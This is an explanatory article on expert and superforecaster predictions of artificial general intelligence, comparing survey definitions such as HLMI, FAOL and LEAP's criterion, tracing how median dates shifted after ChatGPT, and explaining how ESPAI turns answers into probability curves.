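# Expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence and the visible state of AI

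## What is artificial general intelligence, and what is the apparent gap?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, such as writing, calculating, planning, diagnosing an illness or learning a new job. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of that paper. People have since used the term for many kinds of highly capable system, so two people may mean quite different things by it.

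People often claim both that experts say AGI is near and that little visible progress points toward it. If both claims are true, either the experts can see something other people can't, or they are fooling themselves.

Several recent sources support the first claim. In November 2026, the news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that cited experts as saying superintelligent AI, which is well beyond AGI, might arrive as soon as 2027. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, note that some credible forecasters, including heads of AI laboratories, expect AGI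 within one to four years.

Many of the experts who say AGI is near work at the companies that build the systems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a standing panel of experts (LEAP) whose forecasts mostly fall far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the central date for human-level AI is near the middle of the century.

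People usually make the second claim by complaining that AI is overhyped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, responds that nearly everyone underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, including AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). Todd is not neutral, having argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but according to the essay, Todd's own predictions were also too slow.

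Both claims need to be tested, but on different evidence. The first depends on who the experts are, what questions they answered in surveys and how accurate such forecasts have been. The second depends on what current systems can do and what should count as progress toward generality.

### Narrow and general-purpose systems

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than any human can, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as answering a letter. A general-purpose system is a single model that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which can translate a contract, explain a tax rule and find the fault in a computer program.

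The model inside ChatGPT is a language model, and its versatility comes from how developers train it. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Nobody tells the model what subject a text covers, but predicting the next line of a proof, a recipe or a program requires learning something about how such texts are written, so the same training produces skills in many fields.

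After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following requests. It may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on feedback. People or other models compare its answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train it on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A user can then give the model a new task in ordinary words.

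Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding. The last two apply after training. Test-time compute means letting the model work longer on a problem before it answers, and agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long jobs with many steps.

### Definitions of the target

A forecast of AGI is only as clear as its definition of AGI, and the main surveys define it differently. The best-known survey term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), has had two meanings. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, under which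 HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." That paper reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The two meanings are easy to mix up, and Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the older wording to the newer survey's results. From here on, HLMI has the ESPAI meaning.

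ESPAI also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents placed HLMI and FAOL decades apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event.

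The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out LEAP's criterion. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The criterion allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

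Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a scale that rates a system's performance and whether it is narrow or general. Performance runs from Level 0 (no AI) through Emerging, Competent (50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th) and Exceptional (99th) to Superhuman. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who write English. A general system receives a grade if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

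| Target | Source | How good | Across what | Cost limit | Must it be on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Better than human workers | Every task | Below human cost | No |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Better than human workers | Every occupation | Below human cost | No |
| LEAP's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | Yes |
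| Competent AGI | Morris and colleagues | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Most non-physical tasks | None | No |

Suppose a company sells a system that does all office work, from tax returns to software, better than 90% of the professionals who now do it, but at twice their cost. The system can't wire a house. It meets LEAP's criterion and is at least an Expert AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues. It fails HLMI because wiring a house counts as a task, and it would also fail on cost alone. ESPAI asked about house wiring, and the researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance of being feasible within 17 years. The system also fails FAOL as long as electricians have work that machines can't do.

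Conversely, a company might build a machine that does everything, including wiring, and keep it in the laboratory. HLMI would then exist, because its definition requires only feasibility, but LEAP's AGI would not. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents considered manual work when asked about "occupations" but forgot it when asked about "tasks".

The graded scheme is helpful when people argue over whether AGI is already here. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could address so many subjects. Morris and colleagues agreed about the breadth but rated those models only Emerging, because the models wrote short essays and simple code competently but were weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. That rating applies only to the models of 2023. On the graded scheme, the two sides disagree about which level should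 count as AGI. One weakness of the scheme is that it classes systems only as "narrow" or "general", and a system that handles half of all office tasks fits neither label well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality itself in several levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relates their objection that a choice between two labels is too coarse.

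Some researchers would measure AI by its cognitive abilities rather than by the jobs it can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems across ten domains such as reasoning and memory. On its scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a serious gap. Burnell and colleagues also propose ten faculties, but they would give each system a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of one score. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. Beating the median of that sample is much easier than beating a 90th-percentile lawyer at law.

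Other definitions vary even more. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several in a table. Gary Marcus's definition requires flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

Some of the earliest forecast dates are for a much narrower milestone than AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate in April 2026 was mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. An Automated Coder could still be poor at legal work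 and unable to do an electrician's job. Its arrival might bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research, but that is a separate prediction.

### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Even with an agreed definition, a forecaster has to decide which event the date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. The first is capability, when a system that meets the definition exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when the capability becomes part of widely used products and ways of working. The third is the start of social transformation, when the effects appear at scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

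In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right. Anyone who sees normal employment figures in 2035 and concludes that the computer scientist was wrong would be testing a forecast of capability against evidence about transformation. People who complain that AI has achieved little can make the same mistake if they judge it by changes in shops, offices and economic statistics. The opposite mistake is to treat an impressive laboratory demonstration as proof that jobs are about to disappear.

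The length of time between the stages is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI systems, unlike electric motors, might help to deploy themselves. The factory precedent shows that a long lag is possible, but it is weak evidence that AI will have one.

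Survey questions don't always separate the stages. HLMI and FAOL are worded in terms of capability, though Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have taken FAOL to mean actual adoption. LEAP's criterion requires a product on sale, so it falls between capability and deployment. The panel's question adds recognition as a condition, because panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come after AGI does, especially if experts keep arguing about the definition.

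Clarifying targets and stages removes only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### How to read a median forecast

AGI forecasts generally reach the public as a single year. That year is usually the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The other 50% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. ESPAI's median for HLMI is 2047, so that forecast implies an even chance that HLMI will not exist by the end of 2047.

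ESPAI's respondents gave pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the combined result is usually presented as a curve showing the cumulative probability over time. For HLMI, the curve reaches 10% by 2027. A journalist could therefore accurately report, from one survey taken in 2023, either that researchers saw a real chance of HLMI within four years or that they expected to wait more than twenty. For someone who has to prepare for HLMI, the early part of the curve may matter more than the point where it reaches 50%.

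A curve like this is hard to prove wrong with one observation. The forecast puts the chance of HLMI by the end of 2027 at 10%, so its absence would fit the forecast, and its arrival would make the forecast look poor without disproving it. The median also doesn't show how many researchers expect HLMI by 2047. A combined chance of 50% by that year could come from researchers who are all equally unsure, or from a field split into two confident camps.

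The median forecasts also depend on assumptions that headlines tend to omit. ESPAI's question about HLMI told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption, so the 2047 figure excludes the risk of a war or a collapse in research. LEAP's condition makes a larger difference. Its median expert forecast AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. This implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though the calculation is rough because it combines medians of separate answers. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which falls between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

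## When do surveyed experts expect it?

Researchers have forecast when human-level AI will arrive for more than fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022. About forty years later, Müller and Bostrom collected 170 replies with a median of 2040. The research project AI Impacts has run ESPAI since 2016. Between its first two rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to authors from the same conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, released in 2026, presents the 2024 round. Its subtitle, "sooner than we thought", does not include a year.

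| Asked in | Survey | Who answered | How many | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Computers with adult human intelligence | About 2022 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | People at two AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, highly cited researchers | 170 | Machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
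| 2016 | ESPAI | Authors at two leading AI venues | 352 | HLMI / FAOL | 2061 / 2136 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Authors at the same two venues | A few hundred | Machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | ESPAI | Authors at the same two venues | 738 | HLMI / FAOL | 2060 / 2164 |
| 2023 | ESPAI | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | HLMI / FAOL | 2047 / 2116 |
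| 2024 | ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | Human-level capabilities | "Sooner than we thought" |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP Wave 8 | Invited experts | At least 264, counting superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The medians are of different kinds. Michie's is the middle of 67 answers, while an ESPAI date comes from a combined probability curve. HLMI is also a much harder target than Müller and Bostrom's, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers became less confident between the two surveys.

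Even in the 2012–13 survey, the answer depended on who replied. The median was 2040 among people at a conference devoted to AGI and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom warned the 100 researchers in the second group that the results would reflect the field's real views only if nearly everybody answered, but 29 replied.

AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting people based on their publication record. Anyone with a recent paper at one of the chosen venues can take part, including people who work on specialised algorithms and have no particular stake in AGI. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Some bias probably remains because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people who choose a career in AI may be more hopeful about it than others, which would make their forecasts earlier. Training or culture also seems to matter, since in all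 three rounds from 2016 to 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

### The fall between 2022 and 2023

The HLMI date hardly changed at first, going from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, which closed in early August of that year. It then fell by 13 years, to 2047, in the next survey, which ran in October 2023.

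This fall reflects a real change in researchers' opinions. Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023 and got almost four times as many respondents, but people from the new venues held similar opinions to people from the old ones. The questions were also nearly identical. In both years half the respondents received a wording that tends to produce later dates, and in 2023 even that half put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

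Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so almost every respondent to the second survey could have tried a general-purpose system. In the same period, two widely signed public letters warned about the dangers of AI, and governments started to discuss regulating it. The survey can't separate the effect of using the new systems from that of hearing colleagues worry about them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risks, interprets the shift in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* as a sign that researchers were as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else.

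The answers about specific tasks complicate that explanation. ESPAI asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates came forward by only one year on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Part of the reason is that a task researchers already expected within a decade can't come forward by 13 years. Still, the task forecasts changed too little for respondents to have reached the new HLMI date by adding up those changes. They seem to have revised their forecast for HLMI as a whole more than their forecasts for nearer milestones. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

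The FAOL date fell much further, by 48 years, and AI Impacts summed up the two results as a drop of one to five decades. The larger drop is less reliable because the FAOL date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, without any obvious setback in AI to explain it. The 2023 date is therefore only 20 years earlier than the 2016 one. Fewer people also answered the FAOL question in 2023, 774 compared with 1,714 for HLMI.

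Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then estimated how long the rest would take at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far below the 93 they gave for FAOL. The projection assumes steady progress, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

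### LEAP's forecast in 2026

LEAP is a repeated survey of the same people over three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered AGI in two steps.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

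Without that assumption, the rough overall chances are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. That is three years earlier than the experts, which is striking because superforecasters have no professional stake in AI. Superforecasters were much more doubtful in 2022. In a survey from that year cited by 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. Some of the difference comes from that survey's definition of AGI, which also required robotic abilities.

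It is harder to say how LEAP's choice of panelists affects its answers. The organisers look for prominent people, and prominent people in AI may have made their names by being confident about it. Economists and policy researchers, by contrast, study what slows a technology down. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree may also make the forecast date slightly later. An earlier LEAP question with a similar design asked what share of panelists would one day choose a "rapid" scenario, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that the answers were not probabilities of rapid progress. Wave 8 asks for a probability directly.

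LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can show whether individuals change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most panelists stayed within a point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The ratings are for importance rather than the timing of AGI, but they show expectations rising gradually, without a sharp change like that of 2022–23.

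### Groups with much nearer dates

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of catastrophic risk, polled the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median year was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The latest year anyone gave for a 50% chance was 2045, which is earlier than ESPAI's median for HLMI.

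The poll defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. That is close to FAOL, which ESPAI's researchers placed in 2116, yet the two dates are 83 years apart. Leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs must account for some of the gap, and so must the two years of progress between the surveys. Much of the rest probably comes from who was polled. Somebody who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers, so most doubters won't be in this group when it is polled. People can also join the field because the evidence for short timelines convinced them. This selection makes agreement among them weak evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

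Heads of AI companies are an even more selected group, because few people would found or run a company to build AGI if they didn't expect to see it. Predicting an early date also helps them raise money and recruit staff. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. 80,000 Hours gives a range of two to five years for company leaders and criticises their definition of AGI as unclear. It still takes their forecasts seriously, because they see new systems before release and, in its judgement, have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that they will be wrong by only a few years.

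Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that Anthropic's employees expect faster AI progress than American adults do. Among the employees, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

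Selection and company culture presumably explain some of this, but the staff also get more out of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of other adults said it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less. An employee who writes software all day with the newest model may predict the future of that job well but the future of nursing or plumbing poorly. Sacher and colleagues published their results through Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its products, though the comparison would reflect poorly on the company's judgement if the public turns out to be right.

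The earliest dates come from people who forecast AI timelines full time. The best known work at the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company with this technology would, roughly, rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

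Their forecast dates had changed quickly. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given even odds of the superhuman researcher arriving by the end of 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI's own contribution. The team has a selection bias similar to that of the safety leaders, since people rarely forecast AGI for a living unless they think it's coming soon. But it publishes its models and past forecasts, so others can check them. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues also added a note to *AI 2027*, the team's most famous work, to correct a misreading. They explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

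People who enter public forecasts out of interest fall between these insiders and researchers in general. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had nearly 2,000 forecasts on its main AGI question in February 2026. Together they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the site's median forecast was 50 years away. However, both of the 2026 dates were two years later than they had been twelve months earlier. 80,000 Hours considers the question odd because it requires robotic skills, which may arrive late, but not the ability to carry out long projects independently.

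Another survey open to anyone produced an even earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in the previous year's survey was 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. People who volunteer for an online survey about AI progress are likely to be following it closely already.

### Which experts, and which event

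Differences in definition explain less of the disagreement than the choice of experts does. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AI Futures Project gave 35–65% for a very similar event before 2028, even though its definition is in some ways harder to meet, since the system must beat top human experts at virtually every task, not just nine tenths of professionals. LEAP also requires a product on sale and a convinced majority, but those conditions can hardly account for a gap of more than a decade.

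"Experts say AGI is near" is true of company heads, safety leaders and full-time forecasters, if "near" means more likely than not by the early or middle 2030s. It isn't true of AI researchers in general, who have so far given a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the automation of every occupation only by a date in the next century. LEAP's experts are closer to public debate about AI than the average conference author, but their forecasts are no earlier.

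A weaker version of the claim holds much more widely. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and 80,000 Hours reads the same results as a 25% chance by the early 2030s. Most people would call a one-in-four chance of something this large within a decade near enough to prepare for. A headline with the word "may" in it is therefore easy to defend for HLMI, but Croxton's was about superintelligence arriving as soon as 2027. That claim fits the views of full-time forecasters far better than those of the field. The median ESPAI respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. For a researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and superintelligence a 10% chance of following soon after, the combined chance is about 1%, and even then superintelligence could easily arrive after 2027.

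The broad figures may already be out of date. Wave 8 of LEAP closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which led some people who follow AI closely to revise their forecasts. Within two weeks, Mowshowitz (2026) had collected several of these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Because Mowshowitz was collecting changed views, he includes few people whose views stayed the same, although he also gives a section to the many skeptics.

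There is some sign of unease in the wider field too. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher could want a slowdown because of what AI can already do, or because even a small chance of AGI seems too dangerous, so the result doesn't show when they expect AGI. After ChatGPT, researchers moved their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Another shift of that size from 2047 would put their forecast within a year or two of the safety leaders' forecast.

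## How do surveys turn answers into dates?

The 2023 ESPAI's median date for HLMI, 2047, was calculated from the answers of 1,714 researchers, each of whom gave three numbers rather than a single year. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each researcher's three numbers and then averaged the curves. The result depends on the wording of the question, the method of averaging and who replied. Some of these can change the date by more than 13 years, which is how much earlier it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

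### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts asks each timing question in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they say how likely HLMI is to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one framing for the whole survey.

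Suppose a respondent who is given fixed probabilities answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which Adamczewski lists as the median answers in 2023. These answers give three points on a curve of cumulative probability: 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. AI Impacts also needs a probability for every other year, such as 2035 or 2060, before it can combine answers given in different forms.

It fills the gaps with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Each curve has a shape, k, which determines how the probability builds up at first, and a scale, θ, which stretches the curve over more or fewer years. The probability density at t years, which measures how much of the total probability falls around that time, is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). For each respondent, a program searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between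 the three stated probabilities and those on the curve.

A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit this respondent's answers well. The density is then proportional to √t × e^(−t/17). The square root makes it rise from zero and the exponential later makes it fall, so it peaks at 8.5 years and has a long tail. The cumulative probability reaches 10% after about 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. The curve matches the respondent's 10% and 50% answers but reaches 90% three years after the respondent's answer. Small mismatches like this are normal because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points.

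A gamma curve also always approaches 100%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) used gamma curves for the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and they point out that this is wrong for anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive. When an ESPAI respondent typed "never" instead of a number of years, AI Impacts recorded 100 million years.

Some participants misunderstood the questions. Some typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. According to Grace and colleagues, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something will have happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. AI Impacts removed those answers.

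### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The two forms of the question produce different curves, although they ask about the same belief and should produce the same one. The fitted curve above gives HLMI about a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. In the half of the sample given fixed years, the median answers for those dates were 10%, 30% and 50%. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers from each half separately, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and after 34 with fixed years. Because people were randomly assigned to the halves, the difference must come almost entirely from the wording.

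The effect appears across the survey. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. About 85% of those asked about fixed probabilities put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues also found that asking about fixed probabilities shortened the expected wait for human-level AI, by 57%.

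Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This produces a 24-year wait, which gives the 2047 date. If later evidence showed that one form was more accurate, the same answers would put HLMI at about 2040 or 2057, depending on the form.

### Tasks against occupations

A much larger gap separates HLMI, which is about tasks, from FAOL, which is about occupations. Adamczewski's list of the raw answers shows it before any curve fitting:

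| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The combined median date for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so FAOL should arrive before HLMI or soon after it. AI Impacts assigns people to the two questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap.

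Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible causes, including an instruction, given only before the HLMI question, to assume that science continues without major disruption. The instruction probably can't explain the gap alone. On average, respondents gave FAOL a 25% chance within 50 years and HLMI a 55% chance within 40. If the instruction were the only difference, respondents would have to think, roughly, that a major disruption to science was more likely than not within 50 years.

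The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Having just pictured the hardest job they can think of, respondents may well give a later date for all jobs. Those asked about "every task" may never picture anything so hard.

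AI Impacts also tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. These tests led Grace and colleagues to suspect the misreadings about manual work and adoption described earlier.

Grace and colleagues report no experiment that separates these explanations, though one would be fairly simple to run. AI Impacts could give one random group the FAOL question with HLMI's assumption about science attached, and another group the FAOL question without the list of occupations before it. One obstacle is that AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical so that it can compare results across years. This policy has preserved at least one known error from an earlier survey, which is why the HLMI question uses 40 years where the others use 50.

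### Combining many curves

Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 1%, a 10% and an 80% chance of arriving by the same year. The average of their answers is about 30%, but the median is 10%.

Another method is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become 1/99, 1/9 and 4. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives odds of about 0.165, or a probability of about 14%.

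| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 80% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 80% | 30% | 10% | 7% |

If the most doubtful answer drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean and the median barely change, but the geometric mean of odds falls by half. Adamczewski says this sensitivity is attractive in theory if people really mean their extreme answers, but a bad idea if those answers come from overconfidence. The method fails on ESPAI's data anyway, because many respondents give 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined result zero.

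AI Impacts uses the mean. A reasonable argument for this is that if each of the three respondents is equally likely to be right, the correct probability is 30%. But a few confident people can dominate the early part of the curve, where most others give low numbers. Among respondents given fixed years, the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%.

The claim that researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 comes from the averaged curve. In the half of the sample asked about fixed probabilities, a typical respondent put the 10% point at 2028, while in the half asked about fixed years, a typical respondent gave only 10% for 2033. So the claim is roughly right for the first half and too early for the second.

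Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be far worse. Because AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, as AI Impacts does, but then used the median shape and the median scale to draw one curve for the group. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. When they applied it to the 2016 ESPAI answers, the HLMI median was 2058, close to AI Impacts' 2061. Their curve was steeper, so the choice of method affects the early and late probabilities more than it affects the median.

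### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out how much the published dates depend on such choices. The reanalysis combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, takes medians instead of means and replaces the gamma curve. With these changes, the same answers give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2073, rather than by 2047.

The gamma curve matters least. Adamczewski objects that earlier analysts never justified choosing it, and that it distorts some people's answers. When it can't match all three of a person's answers, it tends to pass close to two and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, but the chance on the fitted curve was above 99.9%.

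Adamczewski blames the fitting method, which gives an error of five percentage points the same weight whether the stated probability is 50% or 99%. Near 99%, five points separate a small doubt from a serious one. Log loss, an alternative, penalises errors near 99% more heavily. Adamczewski informally estimates that the original method fits more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly.

But replacing the fitting method, or the whole family of curves, hardly changes the combined forecast. Adamczewski's replacement is a flexible curve that always passes through all three points. Its mathematics is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public. Adamczewski was somewhat surprised that the change had so little effect and suggests that most of the original fits were good enough.

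Nearly all of the 26-year shift in the median comes from combining the two questions. When Adamczewski analysed HLMI and FAOL separately with the new methods, their 50% dates stayed close to the published ones. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled their answers to give both questions equal weight. The 2073 date is therefore roughly a compromise between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations.

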